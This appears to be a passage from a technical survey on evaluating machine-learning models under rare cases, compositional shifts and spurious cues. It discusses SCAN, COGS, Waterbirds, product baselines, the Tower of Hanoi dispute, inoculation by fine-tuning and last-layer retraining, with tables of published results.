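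A company can reduce some of these problems by tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast with this data from real queries. An attacker could still find a new kind of query before the forecast accounts for it.

### Rarity, cues and difficulty

A low score on rare cases has at least three possible explanations, which can occur together. The model may have seen too few examples of them, it may rely on a cue that works only for the majority, or the rare cases may be inherently harder.

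To find out whether difficulty is responsible, the tester can compare rare and common cases that are equally hard. Suppose people rate each case as easy or hard, and the results look like this:

| Cases | Share that are hard | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10% | 96% | 70% | 93.4% |
| Rare, model A | 50% | 96% | 70% | 83.0% |
| Rare, model B | 50% | 86% | 60% | 73.0% |

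The top row shows both models' scores on common cases. Model A scores 10.4 points lower on rare cases, but only because more of them are hard. Model B scores 20 points lower on rare cases, and still scores 10 points lower when rare cases are compared with common cases of equal difficulty, so something else must contribute to its drop.

Human ratings can mislead here, since experts may find a condition hard to recognize partly because they rarely see it. Building the matching into the test is better where possible. McCoy and colleagues did this by using sentences of similar length with the same cipher. For Waterbirds, a tester could paste the same duck onto land and water, so the duck itself is equally easy to recognize in both photos.

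Matching can't show whether a model fails on ducks in forests because of thin coverage or because of a cue. Retraining with more weight on the rare photos can help distinguish the two. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% without adding any new examples. The 56 rare photos, together with what the network had learned from the other birds and from pretraining, therefore contained enough information for most of the task, which suggests that the cue was the main problem. If reweighting doesn't help but collecting more rare examples does, thin coverage is more likely. Reweighting is impossible when the training data contain no examples of a combination.

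The collapsed-lung result would need both checks. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without a drain, and small collapses are harder to see, so some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 may exist because the cases without drains are harder, not because the model relies on drains. A tester could compare the model's results on collapses of similar size with and without drains, then retrain it with more weight on the cases without drains.

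## Compositional stress: familiar parts in new combinations

Compositional stress means testing a model on combinations that never occur in its training data, although each part does. For example, a tester can delete all 56 photos of waterbirds on land from the Waterbirds training set, then test the model on photos of that combination.

### Deleting one combination

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, call this a compositional shift. They describe each input by a set of attributes, such as the kind of bird and the background, and set two conditions:

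- The test contains at least one combination of attributes that is absent from training, but no single attribute value that is absent.
- Inputs with a given combination come from the same distribution in training and in the test.

The second condition rules out other changes. If the test photos were also blurrier than the training photos, the blur could cause a low score.

Mahajan and colleagues took datasets in which every combination occurs, deleted one group at a time from the training and validation data, and left the test set unchanged. The table gives worst-group accuracy with all groups in training, followed by worst-group accuracy with one group missing, averaged over the choice of missing group.

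| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Compositional risk minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3%, then 43.0% | 87.3%, then 42.3% | 86.0%, then 78.7% |
| Blond hair | 52.0%, then 39.0% | 91.0%, then 67.8% | 89.0%, then 81.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 68.0%, then 7.5% | 57.0%, then 34.3% | 74.7%, then 58.7% |

Group DRO can't raise the weight of a group that has no training examples. On Waterbirds, removing a group from the training data eliminated Group DRO's advantage over ordinary training.

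The method in the last column trains a classifier to predict the bird and the background together. Apart from a correction for each group, the score for a combination has to be a sum of one term for the bird and one for the background. The score for the missing group then follows from the other three:

waterbird on land = waterbird on water + landbird on land − landbird on water

The terms for "landbird" and "water" cancel, which leaves the terms for "waterbird" and "land". This works only to the extent that real photos fit the additive form. The method also has to estimate the correction for the missing group from the other groups, and without that step its score on Waterbirds drops from 78.7% to 55.7%.

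The same algebra shows when the task is impossible. If the training data contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, no sum of those two groups gives a waterbird on land. The stars and moons example has the same problem, because its cue was perfect. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a learner can't generalize to combinations that such sums don't cover. However, the sums usually cover many combinations. With five attributes of 100 values each, there are 10 billion combinations, and by their formula about 19,000 randomly chosen ones are enough to cover all the others with a probability of at least 90%.

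### Pairing, length and nesting

In tests on language, "a new combination" can mean three things. A new pairing puts a familiar word in a familiar position where it never appeared in training. Greater length means more parts in a row than any training example had. Deeper nesting puts a structure inside itself more times than any training example did, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced".

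A model can fail at one of these but not the others, so each needs a separate score. Nesting is hard to isolate because more deeply nested sentences are usually also longer.

### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known test of new pairings and greater length. In this dataset, a network translates commands into sequences of actions. For example, in the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", "walk around left" means turning left and taking a step, four times, and "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. "After" means that the second half comes first, so the correct output is LTURN WALK four times, then LTURN LTURN JUMP, for a total of 11 actions.

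The grammar produces 20,910 commands from 13 words. Lake and Baroni split the commands in several ways and trained many designs of recurrent network, which reads its input one word at a time. The table gives the score of the best design for each split.

| Training data | Test data | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of the commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
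| "Turn left" only by itself, other commands in full | "Turn left" inside longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other commands in full | "Jump" inside longer commands | 1.2% |

Nearly all the commands in the random test had not appeared in training as whole commands, but the network still got them right. A random split is therefore a poor test of whether a model has learned the rules of a compositional task, just as a random split of bird photos is a poor test of whether a model relies on backgrounds.

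The network had more evidence about how to use "turn left" than "jump". It saw the action LTURN in the outputs for many other commands, such as "walk left", but saw JUMP only as the whole answer to a one-word command. When Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal representations, "run" was close to "look" (a similarity of 0.73, where 1 is identical), but the nearest neighbor of "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had apparently not learned to represent "jump" like the other verbs. After training that included 8 longer commands with "jump", it got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right, and after 32 it got 88.4%.

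The errors behind the 90.3% score are also odd. One typical network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined a plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It's hard to imagine a person with that pattern of understanding, which suggests that even the network's correct answers didn't come from the rule.

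Some of the failures on longer sequences came from ending the output at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced the network to produce an output of the right length, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, which leaves the remaining failures unexplained. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), calls failure on longer sequences "not too surprising" and focuses on new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". The networks tested in that paper also failed on some of these.

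### COGS

SCAN covers very little of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a larger grammar, and asked networks to translate sentences into logical formulas. One training sentence is "A hedgehog ate the cake". The word "hedgehog" appears in no other training sentence, so the network only ever sees it as a subject. In the test, it has to translate sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog":

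*baby(x₁); *hedgehog(x₄); like.agent(x₂, x₁) AND like.theme(x₂, x₄)

The subscripts are the positions of the words, counted from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the". The formula represents a liking event in which the baby is the agent and the hedgehog is what it likes. A network that has learned to associate "hedgehog" with the agent role will get the formula wrong.

COGS has 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Most are new pairings of this sort, but others are structural. In training, phrases like "on the plate" attach only to objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), while in the test they attach to subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). Nesting is up to two levels deep in training and three to twelve levels deep in the test.

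Kim and Linzen trained three kinds of network from scratch, including a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models. All three scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds, but only 16% to 35% on the new combinations. Structural cases were harder than new pairings. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) explains the difference: a new pairing only requires the network to put a word into a template it already has, whereas a structural case requires a new template.

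Scores on the new combinations also varied a lot between copies trained with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, while ordinary test scores hardly varied, which is again a sign of underspecification.

### Later scores on the same tests

Neither result applies to neural networks in general. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a recurrent network that handles word order and word meaning separately and did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that a pretrained language model solved at least 99% of every SCAN split, including the one for length, after seeing 14 examples. Their prompts made the model break each command into smaller ones and solve those first.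 With ordinary step-by-step prompting, its accuracy was 16%.

On COGS, much of the gap came from training settings. In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised a Transformer's score from 35% to 81% by changing basic settings such as how the network encodes word positions and when training stops. Kim and Linzen had stopped training once the loss on ordinary validation sentences stopped improving. That rule is sensible for i.i.d. performance, but it can end training while the model is still improving on new combinations.

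The output format was another obstacle. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the logical formulas that greatly affect scores. It argues that COGS is meant to test whether a model can work out meanings, but in practice tests whether it can write formulas in one particular notation. For example, twelve nested phrases like "on the table" add 36 words to a sentence, so the subscripts in the correct formula include position numbers that the network has probably never had to write. A network that understood the nesting perfectly could still fail because of these numbers, and its failure would be an artefact of the test rather than a failure of composition.

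### Whether the training data settle the answer

A test of new combinations assumes that the training data point to one right answer, which isn't always true. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two rules fit the data. A learner sees every string of zeros and ones up to four digits long, and the only accepted strings are 01 and 0011. One rule accepts any block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones, and the other accepts just those two strings. The second rule is shorter, but it rejects 000111, which the first accepts.

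Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) ask whether some compositional tasks give the learner enough information to be fair. Both datasets above raise this concern. In SCAN, nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni acknowledge this, which is why they ran the experiment with extra "jump" commands. In COGS, the training data are equally consistent with "on the plate" attaching to any noun and with it attaching only to objects, a kind of restriction found in human languages.

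People would still get these items right, but they bring a lifetime of other language to them, while the networks had only the training set. So a failure here may mean only that the network learned a different rule from the one the designers intended, when the data allowed both. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) separately argues that success on SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalization.

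The test's unfairness doesn't fully explain the failure. A network trained with 8 longer "jump" commands had good evidence that "jump" combines like other verbs, probably more than a person would need, but it failed on most of the other "jump" commands.

### The score that the parts predict

The tests so far compare new combinations with familiar ones. When a task has several steps, the tester can also check whether the model does worse on the whole task than its scores on the individual steps would predict. Most models do worse on two-part problems than on one-part problems simply because there are two chances to go wrong.

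If errors on the parts are independent, and the whole is right only when every part is right, the expected accuracy is the product:

expected accuracy = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A model that solves one kind of part 90% of the time and another 80% of the time should solve 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the problems that need both. If it solves only 55%, its error rates on the separate parts don't explain the 17-point gap. A score of 70% would not be evidence of a compositional failure, even though it is lower than the score on either part.

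The baseline falls quickly as chains get longer. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time should get through 50 steps only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364). An observer who saw both scores might conclude that the model can't combine what it knows, even though 36% is what its single-step accuracy predicts.

The baseline is an estimate, and it can be off because of sampling error or because errors at different steps are not independent. If the tester measured each of the three scores in the first example on 200 separate problems, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 8 to 26 points. To see the effect of dependence, suppose the 98% is an average over two equally common types of problem, one with 100% accuracy per step and one with 96%. The model always completes 50 steps on the first type and does so 13% of the time on the second, so it succeeds in about 56% of cases overall.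 The baseline calculated from the 98% average is only 36%, so a real compositional failure could go unnoticed.

### Two school problems in a row

Hosseini and colleagues used the product baseline in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024), which tests models on pairs of GSM8K problems where the answer to the first is a number in the second. For example, the first might ask how many pens there are in 3 boxes of 12, and the second begin "Let X be the answer to the first question. Maya has X pens and gives away 10." The reasoning gap is the accuracy on the pairs minus the product of the accuracies on the two sets of questions asked separately.

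Most of the models had a clear gap, and it was larger in small, cheap and math-specialized models. Yet some of the small models had scored nearly as well as the large ones on GSM8K itself. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the gap to distraction by the extra text and poor reasoning on the second question, and they found no sign that leaked test questions were responsible. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. School problems are now so easy for leading models that the same test would need harder parts to reveal a gap.

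### Multiplication from remembered pieces

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues examined the steps by drawing each problem as a graph. Each node is an intermediate result, with arrows leading to the results that depend on it. In multiplication, the nodes include one-digit products, carries and partial sums.

GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. The product baseline gives a rough estimate of how far accuracy should fall because of the extra steps alone. Long multiplication needs 9 one-digit products for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit numbers. If 59% reflected independent errors in 9 equally reliable steps, each step would be about 94% reliable, and all 16 steps would succeed about 39% of the time. The actual score was about a tenth of that, so GPT-4 was probably not carrying out the same procedure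 with the same reliability on the longer numbers.

To see what a model might be doing instead, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication problems. It did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, and very badly on larger ones. They then found that more pieces of a test problem's graph had appeared in the training data when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. They conclude that the model was matching stored fragments of calculations, not applying a general method.

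The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but indirect. Problems with round numbers or small digits involve steps that appear often in training, but they are also easier, which would produce some of the same pattern. The sharp drop in accuracy beyond the training sizes is consistent with fragment matching, but also with a general difficulty with longer problems. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and a model that can run code no longer needs to multiply without it.

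### The dispute over long puzzles

The best-known argument about length began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that can grow to any size while the rules stay the same. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

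Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they could have written more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign of basic limits on the models' reasoning.

Critics replied quickly. Lawsen, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made three objections:

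- The models had to write out every move, and for large towers the list doesn't fit in the permitted output.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, six or more pairs can't cross under the rules, so a model that failed to find a way across was right.
- When asked for a short program that prints the moves, models did well on towers that they had supposedly failed to solve.

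The second objection is correct, and those puzzles should not have counted. The first is right only for the largest towers. If each move takes about eight tokens, 13 disks need about 65,000 tokens, slightly more than the limit of 64,000. But 8 disks need only about 2,000, so output length can't explain a failure there unless the model uses nearly all of that limit on reasoning. The third objection changes the task. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, which was not really in doubt for such a famous puzzle, but it doesn't show that the model can carry out several hundred steps without a mistake.

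Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single output had to be long, but the models still had difficulty at around 8 disks. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, however, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The disputed river-crossing failure therefore came mostly from the test, while the disputed Tower of Hanoi failure came at least partly from the models.

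The product baseline deserves more attention here than either side gave it. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time should finish the Tower of Hanoi about 77% of the time with 8 disks and about 36% of the time with 10. Even a very reliable solver would therefore show a steep fall with size if it couldn't check its work. To claim more, a tester has to show that accuracy per move also gets worse. Shojaee and colleagues have one result of that kind, in which models made up to about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than about 5 in a river crossing, so the number of moves alone didn't determine where the models failed. The researchers suggest that the models had seen fewer river crossings in training.

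### Failures that follow a planted shortcut

In all these cases, the tester has to guess which rule the model used. Yang and colleagues avoid this by building the shortcut themselves.

The models evaluate nested expressions and give the last digit of the result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, of which the models keep only the last digit, 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The same small Transformer was trained in two ways. One version, called chain-of-thought, reads the complete record of the calculation so far. The recursive version opens a fresh context for each subproblem, reads only that context, and returns the answer to the larger problem.

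With enough data, both versions became nearly perfect on new expressions of the same kind as in training. The next test used expressions whose records were longer than any in training. Some of the results are below, with length given as a multiple of the training limit.

| Length of the record | Chain-of-thought | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (inside the limit) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
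| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The chain-of-thought version soon does about as well as guessing a digit. The recursive version stays accurate because most of its subproblems look like the ones in training, however long the whole record is. Its accuracy drops in the last row, where some individual subproblems are longer than before.

Yang and colleagues point out that this doesn't show what the chain-of-thought version had learned. So they made new training sets in which a signal in the record always agreed with the answer, and test sets in which it no longer did. In one training set, the result of a deeply nested step equaled the final answer, so the model could copy it. They measured the shortcut rate, the share of test items on which the model gave the answer the signal indicated.

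| Planted signal | Accuracy in training conditions | Accuracy after the link is broken | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a deeply nested step | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| A hidden intermediate number | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% |
| A position-weighted total of earlier results | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |

Across all six signals tested, the rate ranged from 69.7% to 99.3%. A model guessing at random would match a particular digit about one time in ten. The test creates a cue conflict in a calculation, much as pictures of cats with elephant skin do in image recognition. The result is much stronger evidence than a low score because it shows which wrong rule produced the wrong answers.

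The recursive version scored between 86.0% and 99.7% on the same tests, but it couldn't have used the shortcut because the signal is outside the text it reads. The result shows that hiding a cue works if the developer knows which text is irrelevant. Because it comes from small models trained from scratch on artificial data, we can't use it to estimate how often large language models take such shortcuts when nobody has planted one.

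### Combinations the model may have seen

A tester who trains a network from scratch knows which combinations were in its training data, but when a language model is trained on a large part of the web, nobody outside the developer knows, and often the developer doesn't either. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls this problem combination leakage. A tester can keep "jump twice" out of the examples in a prompt, but the phrase certainly appeared somewhere in the model's training data. The SCAN dataset itself has been public since 2017, so pretrained models' high scores on it are hard to interpret.

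If test combinations may have leaked into the training data, a pass is less convincing. A failure still counts, because failing on a combination the model may have seen is, if anything, worse than failing on a new one.

Xu and colleagues propose showing the model all the data, with no combinations held out, and asking it for a program that reproduces the data. In their task, each of four letters controls four cells of a 4 × 4 grid, and each letter has two possible values, which gives 16 grids. A program that uses this structure needs a table of 40 entries (2 values for each of 4 letters and 16 cells), while one that lists every case needs 320. The first program scores 100 and the second scores 0, with a penalty for each grid that a program gets wrong.

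| Model | Each letter controls a row | Each letter controls four random cells |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two columns have the same logical structure and differ only in how the cells are arranged. With random cells, o3-mini's programs were almost always correct, but their tables averaged 318 entries, so the model had practically copied out the data. These programs would have scored well on an ordinary accuracy measure. GPT-4o's programs were shorter but got nearly every grid wrong.

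Random cells are harder to spot than rows, and copying 16 cases is a reasonable way to write a correct program when nobody has asked for a short one. The results therefore don't show that these models can find compositional structure only when it comes in rows. The models are from 2024 and early 2025.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-2

Testing on new, unpublished puzzles is another defense against leakage. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a transformation, and the model has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Many of the puzzles combine several rules or have a rule that depends on context. The official scores come from puzzles that the organizers don't release.

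When Chollet and colleagues presented the benchmark in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first score was therefore not proof that language models can't combine rules they haven't encountered together, at least not for the models that followed within 14 months.

The rise in scores is weaker evidence of how the models solve the puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't score the separate rules alongside their combinations, so there is no baseline from multiplying the accuracies on the separate rules. If a puzzle needs three rules and accuracy on each rises from 31% to 97%, accuracy on the whole puzzle rises from 3% to 91% with no change in the ability to combine rules. Developers could also train on many similar puzzles, which would make both the rules and their usual combinations familiar even if the test puzzles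 stayed secret. The scores would be correct in either case, but alone they don't distinguish these explanations from a new ability to combine rules.

### Interpreting a failure on a new combination

If a model handles the parts but fails on their combination more often than the product baseline predicts, there are several possible causes, and each produces different evidence.

Accumulated step errors are the least interesting explanation, and the baseline mostly accounts for them. If the error rate per step is constant, the first mistake is equally likely at each step the model reaches. If the first mistake repeatedly occurs at the same kind of step, that suggests another cause.

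A limit on output length causes a sudden drop in score at about the same length in quite different problems. The tester can avoid the limit by allowing more output or splitting the work into stages, as in the second round of the Hanoi experiments, and if the score doesn't change, the limit wasn't the problem.

If the model is matching stored fragments, its accuracy should depend on how common those fragments are in the training data, even among problems of equal length and difficulty. Its wrong answers should also be recognizable, since a familiar fragment in the wrong place gives a predictable result. Yang and colleagues could count such answers because they had planted the signal. With an ordinary model, the tester has to write down the expected wrong answer before seeing the model's answers.

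When a split is unfair, copies of the model trained with different seeds may each follow a consistent rule, but not the same one, and a handful of extra examples should be enough to make them agree. The SCAN experiment took more than a handful, so the "jump" result probably arose both because the training data didn't establish how "jump" should combine with other words and because the network was slow to learn from added examples.

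## From a pattern of failures to a cause

A bird classifier that uses only the background fails all four kinds of test. Photos whose background conflicts with the bird count as tail stress if 5% of the training photos are like this and as compositional stress if none are, but the classifier fails on them for the same reason in both cases. So knowing which kind of test a model failed is not enough to identify the cause.

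A pattern of failures may instead come from domain shift, a change in conditions that lowers the performance of almost any model. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* distinguishes this from shortcut learning. Fog, for example, makes birds harder to recognize whatever rule a classifier uses, while putting ducks in forests does the most damage to a classifier that relies on the background.

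### Four classifiers with the same score

In this invented example, four bird classifiers each score 95% on the i.i.d. test. In the training and test data, 95% of birds appear against their usual background, and one photo in ten shows a rare species. The training photos include some ducks in forests and some landbirds in deserts, but no ducks in deserts.

- The background reader ignores the bird.
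- The thin-coverage classifier recognizes every common species but had too few training photos of the rare ones. It calls every rare bird a landbird, which is right half the time.
- The pairing classifier gets 95% of photos right if the species and the background appeared together in training, and guesses if they didn't.
- The unstable classifier has a 95% chance of being right on any photo, and its mistakes fall on different photos in each run.

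For the invariance test, the tester swaps the background from land to water or the reverse. For the counterfactual intervention, the tester starts with photos that have the usual background and pastes in a common bird of the other kind. Both tests use only pairings that occur in training.

| Classifier | Answer changes with the background | Right after the bird is replaced | Right on unusual backgrounds | Right on rare species | Right on ducks in deserts |
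|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background reader | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Thin coverage | 0% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Pairing | 0% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Unstable | 9.5% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The classifier that relies on the background is the easiest to diagnose, because when the background is replaced, its answer always matches the new one. Clumsy image editing could also change some answers, but it wouldn't make them match the new background every time. A tester who used only rare species for the tail test would have missed the problem. The results in its row don't show whether the classifier never learned to recognize birds or recognizes them but gives the background more weight.

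A failure on rare species alone suggests that the training data has too few examples of them, but other causes could produce the same scores. The classifier might rely on a cue that none of the tests changed. White plumage, for instance, could separate the common waterbirds from the common landbirds but not the rare ones. The rare species might also have wrong labels or be hard to tell apart.

The pairing classifier's row is ambiguous too. It gets 95% of duck photos and 95% of desert photos right, so the product baseline predicts about 90% on ducks in deserts, far above the actual 50%. But every desert photo in training showed a landbird, so a classifier that usually relied on the bird but followed the background on half of the duck-in-desert photos would also score about 50%. To tell the two classifiers apart, the tester can use a new pairing in which the background points to the right answer,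 such as owls in deserts if the training data had none. The pairing classifier would also guess on these photos, while a classifier that associates deserts with landbirds would get nearly all of them right.

The unstable classifier looks as accurate as a good one. Its answer changes on 9.5% of photos (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) whether the tester swaps the background or reruns the same photo, so the background isn't responsible. A classifier could also be unstable in a different way, always giving the same answer to the same file but reacting to tiny changes in it. The tester would then see 0% on reruns and 9.5% on background swaps, and might wrongly blame the background. In that case, a trivial edit, such as shifting the photo by one pixel, gives a better noise floor.

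A real model can have several of these problems at once, which makes its scores harder to interpret. Testers can run further experiments to help interpret them, changing the model's training, its last layer or how they combine its answers.

### Adding a few examples

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out whether a failure comes from the training data or from the model. The tester starts with a challenge set, which is a test set built to make models fail, and continues training the model on a small part of it. The tester then scores the model on the original test and on the rest of the challenge set. Liu and colleagues describe three outcomes:

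- The model does well on the challenge set and keeps its original score. The original training data probably lacked variety, since a few examples made up for it.
- Neither score changes much. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of a basic weakness in the model, which couldn't adapt even with examples to learn from.
- The original score falls. The challenge set then conflicts with the original data in some way. Its labels may come in different proportions, for instance, or one of the datasets may contain a cue that the other lacks.

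They tried the method on six challenge sets. In five, the model judges how a premise and a hypothesis relate, and in the other it answers questions about a passage.

| Challenge set | How it differs from the original data | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Gap closes, original score holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Gap closes, original score holds |
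| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change in either score |
| Numerical reasoning | New sentence pairs about quantities | Gap closes, original score falls |
| Distracting sentence | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | Gap partly closes, original score falls |

On the word-overlap and negation sets, one model needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap between its original and challenge scores. That is less than 0.03% of the number of examples in its original training data.

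A closed gap doesn't always mean the model learned the intended skill. The same model closed the whole gap on numerical reasoning with 100 examples, which are hardly enough to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer more than 80% of that set. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". Inoculation had probably replaced one shortcut with another. On the passage questions, 400 examples closed more than 60% of one model's gap, but the misleading sentence always came last, so the model may have learned to ignore the last sentence.

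The successes on word overlap and negation could have a similar explanation. Every altered hypothesis in a set ended with the same phrase, so a model could learn to ignore that phrase and still rely on word overlap elsewhere. A tester could check this by inoculating the model with one phrase and testing it with another.

When neither score changes, we learn only that this amount and kind of training didn't help. The spelling result is fairly informative because a version of the model that could read individual letters did no better, so the problem wasn't only how the model represented whole words. The length result is less informative because one of the two models had a gap of only 2.5 points to begin with.

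All the models in these experiments are older than BERT, so the scores are not evidence about current language models. Later work has had the same difficulty interpreting results. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) used 100 to 300 examples to inoculate a RoBERTa model that reasons about tables. The model improved on the counterfactual examples but got worse on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses inoculation as a remedy as well as a diagnosis, and discusses the risk that a model overfits to peculiarities of the challenge set.

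For the thin-coverage bird classifier, a sensible treatment would be to add a few photos of each rare species to the training data. If its score on new photos of those species rose to normal, thin coverage would be the likely cause. The classifier that relies on backgrounds could reverse its rule, and call every bird on land a waterbird, if all the added photos show birds on unusual backgrounds. Its score on conflicting photos would then rise, but its score on the original test photos would collapse. Half of the added photos should therefore have the usual background, so that neither the old rule nor its reverse does better than chance on them.

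### Retraining only the last layer

Inoculation can change every part of a network, so it doesn't show whether the model that relied on backgrounds had already learned to recognize birds. A tester can find out by retraining only a small part of the network.

An image network's earlier layers turn a photo into a list of features, and its last layer is a linear classifier on those features. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, and the network answers "waterbird" when their weighted sum is positive. If the weights are 1 for the bird and 2 for the background, a duck in a forest gets 1 − 2 = −1, and the network calls it a landbird. Setting the background weight to zero corrects the error without changing the features. Changing the last layer's weights can fix this kind of error only if the earlier layers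 produce a feature for the bird.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this into a method. They discard the last layer of a trained network and train a new one on a small set of photos in which all groups are equally common. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%.

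They also trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on their usual backgrounds, then tested the networks on the same kinds of birds against a plain gray background.

| Usual backgrounds in training | Worst group, birds on land or water | Worst group, birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without conflicting photos and failed badly on them in the test, but it recognized birds on gray about as well as the others did. It could therefore recognize the birds themselves, but its answers followed the background when the two conflicted.

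One weakness of this evidence is that the networks had already trained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognize birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of pictures like those Shah and colleagues had used, with a simple digit above a more complex image. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks misclassified every example in the worst group. But for two of the three kinds of complex image, a new last layer could still identify what the image showed with high accuracy.

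The exception was a dataset with cars and trucks below the digits, where the complex feature was much harder to learn. When the digit predicted the label only 99% or 95% of the time, a new last layer recovered the vehicles as well. Shah and colleagues' networks may therefore have represented more features than they used, though they probably hadn't learned the hardest ones when the simple feature predicted the label perfectly.

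Kirichenko and colleagues point out a problem with blanking out the cue. A black square in place of the digit looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels, so a network could still use that part of the image to choose an answer.

Recovery can also be partial. On sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO. On the pictures in which shape and texture conflict, a new last layer trained on repainted photos raised ResNet-50's shape score from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those photos gave 81.4%. The original network may have lacked some of the shape features or contained them in a form that a weighted sum couldn't use. A failed recovery doesn't show which.

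*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used the same method to compare features from different kinds of training. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, it found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from specialized methods such as group DRO. Much of the benefit of those methods may therefore come from how the last layer weights the features.

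A model can still rely on the shortcut after a successful recovery. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to the spurious correlation. For example, if a single feature mixes information about the bird and the background, the new layer can't use the information about the bird without also using the information about the background.

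### Averaging over edited inputs

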